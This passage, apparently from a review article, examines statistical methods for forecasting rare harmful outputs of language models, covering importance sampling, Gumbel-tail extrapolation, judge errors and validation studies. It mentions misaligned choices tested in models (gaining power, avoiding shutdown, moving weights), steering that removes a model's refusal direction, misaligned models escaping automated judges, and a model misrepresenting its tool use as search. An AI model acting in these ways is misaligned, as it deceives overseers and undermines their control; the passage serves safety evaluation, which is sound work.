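A model can word the same harmful instructions in many ways, and the probability of a fixed text covers only one of them. If there were 1,000 equally likely wordings, p would be 1,000 times the computed figure. The correction has to be made before the line is fitted, because multiplying p by a constant shifts L by a constant, which changes the line's slope on the ψ scale. Suppose the fixed text accounts for a tenth of the bad outputs to every query in the running example. Fitting the line to the text's probabilities and multiplying the forecast by ten gives 9% for the worst query in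 a million, while fitting the line to p gives 5%.

The share probably also varies between queries. One query may produce the chosen text word for word, while another produces equally harmful instructions in different words, so the shortcut can misrank the queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may not reflect the real chance of a useful harmful answer. They also sampled outputs and searched them for the keyword, which comes closer to measuring p, although a keyword can also appear in a warning.

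### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps the full range of wordings but makes bad outputs more common. The developer samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and then gives each bad output a weight to correct for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. With k outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

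p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the bad outputs

If the altered model writes a bad answer 1,000 times as often as the original would, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every bad output that the original can.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a query, A and B, and p = 0.0001.

| Answer | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight P/Q | Expected number in 1,000 outputs | Contribution to the estimate |
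|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 250 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Any harmless answer | 0.9999 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 700 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.0001, with a standard error of about 7% of that value. Plain sampling would need about two million outputs to be as precise.

The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the altered model gives B a probability of only 0.0001 instead of 0.05, so that B's weight is 0.5. About 90% of the time, 1,000 outputs will not include B, and the estimate will be about 0.00005, half the true value. The developer will see about 250 harmful outputs with identical weights and have no reason to doubt the result. In most of the remaining cases, B appears once and adds 0.0005, which makes the estimate more than five times too high. The estimates average out to the true value over many runs,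 but a single run is almost never accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that a developer can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered model produces some kinds of failure too rarely.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by activation steering, which changes the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these numbers over 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones separately, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often.

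Removing too little leaves harmful answers rare, but removing too much produces answers that the original model would rarely write, and the weights become very uneven. Angell and colleagues could keep the two models close by blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching to the original after a certain number of tokens. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests, then used one altered model for all requests.

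On the 313 harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 1,000 altered outputs per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary outputs. Angell and colleagues report that, across their tests, the method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in samples was largest when the behaviour was rarest.

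The brute-force estimates are imprecise when p is small. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% confidence interval for p from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which brute force found no harmful answer, so the comparison covers about three quarters of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B but fewer than a fifth of those to Olmo-3-7B. The excluded requests have no reference value, and they are the ones for which a method that needs less compute would be most useful.

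An independent test was less favourable to the steering method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, compared it with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method generates many outputs in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy those that seem likely to lead to the behaviour and drop some of the others. It weights each output so that the estimate stays correct on average, and it never alters the model. The table gives errors for the average of five runs of 1,024 outputs each. The last column is the standard error of plain sampling with the same number of outputs.

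| Type of request | p from 10,000 outputs | Error, steering | Error, Liu and colleagues' method | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

At these fairly high probabilities, neither method clearly improved on plain sampling. But the steering hardly worked in this test, since the steered model gave harmful answers only about as often as the original (2.3% of the time in the first row). The result shows that the method depends on good tuning, but gives little evidence of how accurate a well-tuned version would be.

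Changing the definition of harm causes another problem for altered models. Liu and colleagues sampled toxic stories from a very small model, then loosened the definition of "toxic" until toxic stories were about 6.6 times as common. When they reused the old samples, the steering method's estimate was 58% too low, because an altered model tuned to the old definition rarely writes the newly included stories. The better versions of their own method were off by 1% or 2%.

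### How much does the wording of a request matter?

Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safety training. The paraphrases usually kept the meaning but often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated p was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful paraphrase.

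Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of paraphrasing, so Angell and colleagues checked it with ordinary sampling, using 100 requests and 100 outputs for each. With the original wording, 11% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% with the paraphrase that had looked most harmful. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

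An elicitation probability therefore applies only to an exact wording, not to a whole topic. A developer who tests one wording of each dangerous request will probably miss the riskiest wordings, however precisely they measure p. Angell and colleagues then used the paraphrases to predict the highest risk among wordings they had held back.

### Even rarer outputs

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities in a simpler setting. They fed random strings of tokens to models with one to four layers, always took the most probable next token, and estimated how often it would be a particular token. Without random sampling, each query has a p of either 0 or 1, so they were estimating a behaviour frequency.

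Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true frequencies of their target outputs, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested estimation methods that could each use only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling favoured input tokens that made the target output more likely. Another method fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated it, which can work even if no sampled input produces the target output. Both methods were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

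Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, an account of the same work, explains why the second approach may still be needed. If a model computed a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen code, but the probability of that code would be easy to calculate by treating the codes as random. The account also acknowledges that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since a developer could block a dangerous token with a filter.

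Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied whole passages from a small model trained on children's stories. They used Markov chain sampling, in which each new sample is a modification of the last. At each step they cut the current story short, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule that favoured unusual stories. They then corrected for this preference to recover the original probabilities. Using about 400 million tokens for each method, they found stories orders of magnitude rarer than those from plain sampling.

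Some of Dorman and colleagues' estimates for the rarest stories changed by almost their full value when they doubled the length of the chains, so these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The method works without access to a model's weights, but it needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour, such as the reading difficulty score they used. A judge that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't provide such a score. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on words that a model seldom writes, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

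Yang and colleagues instead trained an altered copy of the model for each rare event. They mostly tested whether a given token would appear in an output of up to 50 tokens, because they could closely approximate the true probability. For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from just 128 outputs fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth. But training took 38,400 outputs for each event. For an event with a probability near 0.0001, plain sampling took less than half as much computation overall. The method would suit a forecast for 1,000 queries only if one altered model could be used for many of them.

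### Errors that enter the tail

The double logarithm in the elicitation score reduces the effect of errors in p, but they still matter. At p = 0.001, doubling or halving p moves ψ by about 0.1. In the running example, that is a third of the difference in ψ between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 queries.

Sampling errors also tend to push the forecast upward, because it uses only the ten highest estimates, which are more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose that all 1,000 queries have p = 0.001 and that the developer samples 1,000 outputs for each. The average query fails once, but by chance about 19 queries will fail four times or more, and one may well fail six times. If the top ten include one query with six failures, three with five and six with four, the Gumbel-tail method forecasts a worst-query risk of about 2% for a million queries. The true figure is 0.1%, so chance alone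 has made the forecast about 20 times too high. Measuring the top queries again with fresh outputs removes most of this bias, though it won't find a risky query that looked safe the first time.

A query that never fails during sampling has an estimated p of zero, so L is infinite and the query has no finite score. A query with p = 0.0001 has about a 90% chance of producing 1,000 outputs without a failure. If it does fail, its estimate is at least 0.001, or ten times the true value. A developer who drops the zeros would keep only the overestimates for such queries.

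Wu and Hilton avoided estimates of zero by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not know those probabilities. They scored the methods in a way that allows zeros and found that the ranking depended on which errors were penalized more heavily. Extrapolating from activations tended to overestimate the probabilities, so it did better when underestimates carried the heavier penalty.

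Errors by the judge that labels outputs can distort the results more than any of this. Suppose that p = 0.0001 and that an automated judge flags 90% of harmful outputs but also one in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and misses only 10, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the estimate of p is 0.00109, about 11 times too high.

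These false alarms make the forecast for the worst query too optimistic, even though they raise the estimated risk of every query measured. With the same judge, the one-in-100 query in the running example appears to have p = 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, and the one-in-1,000 query appears to have 0.0019 instead of 0.001. The rarer query now appears less than twice as risky as the other, instead of ten times, so risk seems to rise slowly as queries get rarer. The forecast for the worst query in a million therefore falls from 5% to about 0.8%.

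Importance sampling doesn't avoid this problem, because harmless answers have large weights. In the example with answers A and B, a single false alarm among the 1,000 outputs would add 0.0014 to the estimate, which is 14 times the true p. The developer can at least tell from such a large weight which output to check.

Subtracting the judge's false alarm rate works only if the developer knows that rate very precisely. In the example, using a rate of 0.0009 instead of 0.001 would double the corrected estimate of p. Having people read the flagged outputs is safer, and a million outputs would give them about 1,100 to read. They would still miss any harm that the judge did not flag, and Angell and colleagues caution that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that escape the judge.

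## How accurate were the forecasts when checked against larger sets of queries?

Jones and colleagues proposed the Gumbel-tail method and tested it broadly, and others have since run a few narrower tests. In the original tests, forecasts of the highest probability that a model would produce a fixed harmful text were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Forecasts of larger probabilities, such as how likely a model is to pick the worse of two answers, were typically off by well under a factor of two. Schwarzer and Niekum later tried the method on real users' prompts and found that, for each of eleven models, its forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes.

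### Holding back most of a large pool

All these tests have the same basic design. Researchers collect a large pool of queries from one source and measure the elicitation probability p of each. They make a forecast from a small random sample, the evaluation set, and check the forecast against the rest of the pool. With a pool of 100,000 queries, for instance, they can use 1,000 to forecast the highest p among 90,000 others, and then look up the actual highest value. Engineers check Weibull's size effect in much the same way.

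Because both parts come from the same pool, the design tests only the extrapolation. In real use, the queries may also change after the evaluation, and users may adapt to the model's answers.

The size of the pool limits how far a test can extrapolate, because the researchers have to score every query in it. For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues extrapolated to as many as 900 times the number of queries in the evaluation set. They expect forecasts for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, about three times the distance from 1,000 to 90,000 on the same plot.

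The main measure of accuracy is the log error, which is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. A log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10, and a log error of 2 means a factor of 100.

### Dangerous instructions

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. They discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They then computed the probability that each of four Claude models from 2024 would reply with one fixed harmful text. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and their base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

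The forecasts covered the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The Gumbel-tail method had a mean log error of 1.67, a factor of about 50, and the log-normal baseline had a mean log error of 2.37, a factor of about 240. The next table averages the results over the nine deployment sizes.

| Evaluation queries | Mean log error, Gumbel-tail method | As a factor | Mean log error, log-normal baseline | As a factor |
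|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 105 | 2.41 | 260 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50 | 2.40 | 250 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 43 | 2.35 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22 | 2.33 | 210 |

Extra evaluation queries helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because the highest scores in a larger evaluation set are more likely to lie in the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The baseline's mean and standard deviation hardly change after 100 queries, so more data can't correct a curve of the wrong shape.

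The effect of deployment size on accuracy is less clear. Jones and colleagues write that both methods lose accuracy as the deployment set grows, but for three of the four evaluation sizes, the Gumbel-tail method's average error was lower at 90,000 queries than at 10,000. With 100 evaluation queries, it fell from 2.15 to 1.33. A pool of 100,000 queries can supply only one deployment set of 90,000, so with 19 topics and four models, each average at that size comes from at most 76 forecasts. That is probably too few to measure how quickly accuracy falls as the deployment set grows.

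An error by a factor of 50 was less serious here than it would be for a true probability of 1%, because most of these probabilities were far smaller. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome was below 0.02 in every setting.

Chance also accounts for part of the log error, because the worst query differs from one deployment to the next. In the running example, this typically changes the worst query's p by a factor of less than two. But the same relative change in L, about 12%, would change p by a factor of five if p were one in a million, and by a factor of about 15 if p were one in ten billion. Log errors are therefore bound to be larger for rarer behaviours, even if the method works equally well for them.

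The errors also varied widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the outcome, but they do not make clear whether this covers every evaluation size. If it does, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 2,500) for the overall mean error to be as high as 1.67. If it covers only forecasts from 1,000 queries, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 2.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 160).

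The paper also reports a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A developer can't tell from either percentage which forecasts are inaccurate.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. Jones and colleagues compare both figures with 50%, but the right benchmark is different for each method. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the tail quantile Q(n), which the worst of n queries exceeds about 63% of the time, so even perfect forecasts would be too low that often. The 34% therefore indicates a stronger tendency to overestimate risk than the comparison with 50% suggests. The baseline forecasts the expected maximum, which the worst query exceeds about 43% of the time, so its 72% shows a clear tendency to underestimate risk, the more dangerous error.

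### How many bad queries, and whether anything goes wrong

To test forecasts of behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues set probability thresholds from 10% to 90% and forecast what fraction of queries would exceed each one. The researchers used keyword probabilities because the fixed texts rarely have probabilities this high. They made forecasts only when fewer than one query in M exceeded the threshold, where M is the size of the evaluation set. A typical evaluation set would therefore contain no query above the threshold.

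The mean log error was 0.80 for the Gumbel-tail method, equivalent to a factor of about six, and 3.66 for the baseline, equivalent to a factor of about 4,500. The baseline's error rose from 3.31 with 100 evaluation queries to 4.04 with 1,000. A likely reason is that larger evaluation sets restricted the test to rarer queries, which are further from the ordinary ones that determine the baseline's curve.

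Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic, which let them separate chance error from systematic error. When they averaged the forecasts from all the sets on a logarithmic scale, the Gumbel-tail method's error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, but the baseline's fell only from 3.66 to 3.45. About half of the Gumbel-tail error came from the chance selection of queries, while nearly all of the baseline's error was systematic. A developer with a single evaluation set can't average out the chance error. The thousands of forecasts also aren't all independent, because the evaluation sets came from only 19 topics.

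The test of aggregate risk, the probability of at least one bad output, used the fixed texts again. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts from 1,000 queries had a mean log error of 1.29 (a factor of about 19), compared with 2.52 for the baseline (about 330). Its error rose only slightly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

The larger deployments are weaker tests than their size suggests. Jones and colleagues had only 100,000 queries per topic, so they simulated deployments by sampling from that pool with replacement. A deployment of 500,000 queries therefore contains repeats and can't include a query riskier than the worst in the pool. They acknowledge that this slightly understates the risk for deployments above 100,000 queries. The result gives no information about queries rarer than one in 100,000.

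### Sampled answers

A fixed text covers only one wording of a harmful answer, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled answers. They counted how often the keyword appeared in 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 on topics where it was rare. The test used 10,000 queries in total. It excluded topics where any query in a first batch of 100 had a p of 0.5 or higher, because an ordinary test would already have found the problem.

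The mean log error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues could not use the log-normal baseline because too many queries never produced the keyword, so they compared the method with the simplest possible forecast, that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst evaluation query. That forecast had a log error of 0.47, a factor of about three, so extrapolating was more accurate. For behaviour frequency, the log error was 0.76, about the same as in the test with keyword probabilities.

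When a deployment set contained a query with p above 0.5 but the evaluation set did not, the method forecast a value above 0.5 in 75% of cases. Developers would want such a warning, but the 75% would mean more alongside a false alarm rate, because a method that always forecast a value above 0.5 would score 100%.

With 100 outputs per query, the lowest measurable nonzero p is 1%, so this test covered fairly common failures. The extrapolations were also short, at most a factor of 100. Sampling noise inflates the highest estimates in both the evaluation and deployment sets, so comparing the two can't show the full effect of that noise.

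### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

Developers often adapt a model to a particular use with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Jones and colleagues tested whether some system prompts would make a model choose harmful actions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and 107 questions with two possible answers each. One answer to each question was misaligned. It would give the model more power in 41 questions, help it avoid being shut down in 33, and move its weights or other important information elsewhere in the other 33. Each system prompt served as a query, and p was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer.

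The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These errors are much smaller than the 1.67 for dangerous instructions, mostly because the probabilities are larger. For example, if the true value is 80%, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of 1.25.

In the more useful cases, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had p above 0.5, the Gumbel-tail method had a log error of 0.19 and the baseline had one of 0.28, equivalent to factors of about 1.5 and 1.9. The gap was again much wider for behaviour frequency, with log errors of 1.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 4.10 for the baseline.

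The baseline did about as well as the Gumbel-tail method when Jones and colleagues combined questions. For each system prompt, they calculated the average, the geometric mean and the lowest of the probabilities for ten questions about the same type of action. The baseline had the smaller absolute error on these scores (0.056 against 0.073), while the Gumbel-tail method had the smaller log error (0.10 against 0.14). The baseline's forecasts were still too low about 80% of the time, against about 22% for the Gumbel-tail method, so a developer who cared mainly about avoiding underestimates would still prefer the Gumbel-tail method.

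Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### Using a forecast to make a decision

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts were accurate enough to guide a choice between two models for generating queries. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to find the single most effective harmful query could generate many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or far fewer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. They scored a small number of queries from each model and forecast which option would find the more effective query.

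The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues also noticed that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and that this tendency grew as the forecasts extrapolated further.

### Reworded requests

Angell and colleagues ran a different check with the paraphrases described in the previous section, 25 rewordings each of 309 harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, about 2,300, to the evaluation set and the other 5,400 to the deployment set. They used the evaluation set to predict the chance that the worst query in the deployment set would exceed various thresholds. They found the predictions reliable, but presented the comparison as a graph without giving a number for the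 error.

This task was easier than those Jones and colleagues set, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues used the formula 1 − F(x)ⁿ with the measured distribution of p as F, without fitting or extending a tail. This gives a zero chance that any deployment query will exceed the highest p in the evaluation set, even though the riskiest of all the rewordings has a 70% chance of falling in the deployment set. Their approach can therefore work for thresholds within the measured range, but not for the more extreme queries that a developer with a much larger deployment would need to forecast.

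A random split also puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. On average, seven or eight of a request's 25 rewordings land in the evaluation set, and there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 309 requests has no rewordings there. The test shows that measurements on some wordings carry over to other wordings of the same requests. To test whether they carry over to new requests, a researcher would have to keep all rewordings of each request on the same side of the split.

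### Real users' prompts

The tests so far used queries that language models wrote or reworded. Schwarzer and Niekum instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to share what they wrote. They took 85,601 different English prompts from conversations that the dataset labels as toxic. For each prompt, they calculated the exact probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words, so there was no sampling noise.

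The tests covered six models from the Qwen3 family and five from the Gemma 3 family, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The evaluation and deployment sets varied in size, and the draw was repeated 200 times for each combination of sizes. With 44 evaluation prompts, each model's median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows each model's result at the deployment size where its median forecast was the largest underestimate.

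| Qwen3 model | Forecast too low by a factor of | Gemma 3 model | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8 | 270 million parameters | 55 |
| 1.7 billion | 46 | 1 billion | 5 |
| 4 billion | 26 | 4 billion | 34 |
| 8 billion | 26 | 12 billion | 160 |
| 14 billion | 28 | 27 billion | 246 |
| 32 billion | 19 | – | – |

The table shows no consistent trend in error with model size. It gives each model's largest error across deployment sizes, so it does not compare the models at the same deployment size.

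The evaluation sets were also very small. The ten highest of 44 scores are the top 23% of the prompts, too large a share to represent the tail well, while the ten highest of 1,000 are the top 1%. Even with 100 evaluation queries, Jones and colleagues had a mean log error of about 2, so errors this large are not surprising. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because more than half of the forecasts here were too low at the sizes in the table, compared with only about a third of theirs. The forecasts here were too low because the riskiest prompts scored higher than the fitted line predicted.

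In a related test, individual forecasts had large errors even though the deployment sets were only 20 times as large as the evaluation sets. Schwarzer and Niekum divided toxic WildChat prompts into groups with different selections of offensive words, then used 44 prompts from a group to forecast the worst of 891 others. Before any fine-tuning, the root-mean-square error was 1.1 orders of magnitude for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 1.9 and 2.6 for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

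With a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model and deployment sets ten times the size of the evaluation sets, the forecasts were too low on average from 1,000 evaluation prompts, nearly right from 5,000 and too high from 25,000. The last result needs some caution because Schwarzer and Niekum drew 250,000 deployment prompts from a pool of about 121,000. As in the largest simulations by Jones and colleagues, the deployment sets repeated prompts and could not contain any prompt worse than the worst one in the pool, which makes a forecast more likely to look too high.

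Whether the forecast is too high or too low also depends on what the researchers score. At the middle size, 5,000 prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum tried five scores, including the length and toxicity of the replies in the dataset. On average, the forecast was too high for four scores and too low for the fifth. Given the WildChat results, developers can't rely on the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found, but the results don't show that the method always underestimates risk on real prompts.

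### Frontier models and real deployments

As of early December 2026, no known published study had tested a tail forecast on a 2026 frontier model or compared such a forecast with failures counted after release. Two studies cover parts of this gap.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long replies. They turned random numbers into prompts and approached the rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above some length, and one in ten of those produces a reply above a greater length, then one prompt in 100 exceeds the greater length. Repeating this step let them estimate the probability of rare events with as few as 200 replies. But the prompts were artificial, and they state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur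 in deployment. They measured rare behaviour on these prompts directly rather than forecasting it from a smaller set.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with real deployments of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the observed rate of misbehaviour as the forecast, without extrapolating a tail. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each model, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

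The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the results were examined. They were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They did better in the cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test that holds back part of one pool can't detect errors caused by such differences, because the researchers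 score both parts with the same software.

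## What do the forecasts assume, and how do they err when an assumption fails?

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that log survival remains linear in the elicitation score far beyond the evaluation data. It also assumes that the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that will be riskiest after release, and that all queries are independent draws from one source. For most of these assumptions, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how much error a violation adds. They also found that the forecasts are usually too high on average even when every assumption holds.

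They define the error as the forecast score minus the score of the worst deployment query, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. It is approximately

error ≈ T + C − G + D

| Term | Source of the error | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| T | Chance, and the way the method fits its line | Usually too high |
| C | Curvature of the tail | Too high for a light tail, too low for a heavy one |
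| G | A rare, risky kind of query missing from the evaluation set | Too low |
| D | A change in the source of queries after the evaluation | Too low if the new queries are riskier |

The terms can cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove the assumptions hold. To compare the terms, Schwarzer and Niekum express each in units of the tail's slope, s, which is the rise in score when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer. On a straight tail, s equals 1/|a|. In the running example s is 1/8, and an error of one such unit changes L by about 13%.

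### Chance and the fitted line

Even if the tail is exactly straight, the ten highest scores in an evaluation set scatter around the true line by chance, and the effect of this scatter doesn't average out to zero. The effect is T = s × Z, where Z is a random number whose distribution depends only on how many scores the forecaster fits, the ratio of deployment to evaluation queries, and the formula for estimating survival. That distribution is therefore the same for every model.

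The next table uses their values for the running example, with 1,000 evaluation queries. Bias is the average forecast score minus the true tail quantile.

| Deployment queries | Bias, in units of s | True tail quantile | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.10 | 2% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.83 | 5% | 13% |

Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed these biases by running the method on a million simulated evaluation sets with exactly straight tails. The bias is smaller if the developer wants to predict the worst query's score rather than the tail quantile, because that score exceeds the quantile by 0.58 units on average. For 100,000 queries, the bias falls from 2.1 units to 1.5, and the average forecast matches the expected worst score among about 460,000 queries.

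The bias grows by 0.73 units with each tenfold increase in deployment size. This may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more as they extrapolated further.

Most of the bias comes from the usual estimate of survival, i/(M + 1). It gives the correct average for the survival at the i-th highest score, but the method fits its line to the logarithm of survival, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores lies on average at about the one-in-1,780 level, but the method plots it at one in 1,001. The tenth-highest lies at about one in 105 and is plotted at one in 100. The ten highest scores therefore typically span a factor of 17 in rarity, but the method plots them across a factor of ten, so the fitted line makes the score rise too quickly as queries get rarer.

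Fitting the regression in the direction that minimises errors in log S adds to the bias. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, as in many of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the survival formula contributes 1.08 units of bias and the regression direction contributes 0.50.

A forecaster can remove nearly all of the bias by changing the survival formula to (i − 0.44)/(M + 0.12), which Irving Gringorten proposed in 1963. This formula assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a survival probability of one in 1,786. Across 49 combinations of deployment ratio and number of fitted scores, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the bias against the worst query ranged from −0.42 to 0.20 units with this formula, compared with −0.07 to 3.11 with the usual one.

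Schwarzer and Niekum also derived an exact correction, which keeps the usual formula but reads the fitted line at a less extreme level. In the running example, a developer who wants the one-in-100,000 value would read the line at about one in 20,000. The right level depends on the number of fitted scores, and they proved that no fixed survival formula can avoid this dependence with the regression that Jones and colleagues use. If the forecaster instead minimises the errors in the scores, a single set of plotting positions removes the bias for any number of fitted scores. Schwarzer and Niekum derived the exact corrections after running their experiments, so they have proved them but not tested them on language models.

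Correcting the average error does little to reduce the random error, which is larger. For the 44 and 891 queries above, the error has a standard deviation of about 3.1 units, three times its average. In the running example, an error of that size in a forecast for 20,000 queries would change a value of 0.9% to about 4% or 0.1%. The exact corrections reduce the mean squared error from 10.4 to about 7. No forecast that uses only the ten highest scores and shifts and scales with them can get below 5.1.

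Schwarzer and Niekum argue against keeping the bias as a safety margin, because the size of the bias depends on the number of fitted scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They suggest making the forecast accurate and then adding a deliberate margin.

### When the tail bends

On a straight tail, the score rises by the same amount each time queries become ten times rarer. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because each rise is smaller than the last, and too low if the tail is heavier, because each rise is larger. The term C is proportional to −q″, where q is the score as a function of log n and q″ is the rate at which its slope changes at the edge of the evaluation data.

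In the running example, the score rises by 0.288 between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels. The one-in-a-million query would have an elicitation probability of about 3% if each later rise were 10% smaller than the one before, and about 9% if each were 10% larger. The straight-line forecast is 5% in both cases.

To measure this effect on real data, Schwarzer and Niekum scored prompts and replies from WildChat in several ways. They used 5,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 50,000, then split the average forecast error into its parts. The remainder in the table is the error left after subtracting the terms for chance and curvature. All values are in units of s.

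| Score | Chance and fitting | Curvature | Remainder | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 0.79 | −1.30 | 2.36 | 1.85 |
| Toxicity of the reply | 0.79 | −6.13 | 7.80 | 2.46 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | 0.79 | −3.81 | 3.37 | 0.35 |
| Average negative log-probability per token | 0.79 | −0.26 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Given the curvature at the edge of the evaluation data, the forecasts for reply length and toxicity should have been too low, but they were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum think these scores have a ceiling that the worst deployment queries approach and the evaluation queries don't. The fitted line continues past that ceiling. When they repeated the calculation on a uniform distribution, which has a ceiling by definition, they got a similarly large positive remainder, 5.65.

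The ceiling is plausible, but the split between curvature and remainder is unreliable. For reply length, estimating the curvature from a narrower part of the tail gave a curvature of −4.71 and a remainder of 5.75. Using a wider part gave 2.48 and −1.55, though the sum hardly changed. A developer who measures curvature at the edge of the data therefore can't count on it to show even the direction of the forecast error.

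The accuracy of the fit also depends on how many scores it uses. Even if the tail is straight, the best slope estimate has a standard error of about 33% with ten scores and 14% with 50. But the 50 highest scores from 1,000 evaluation queries extend down to the level that one query in 20 exceeds, where the tail may have a different shape.

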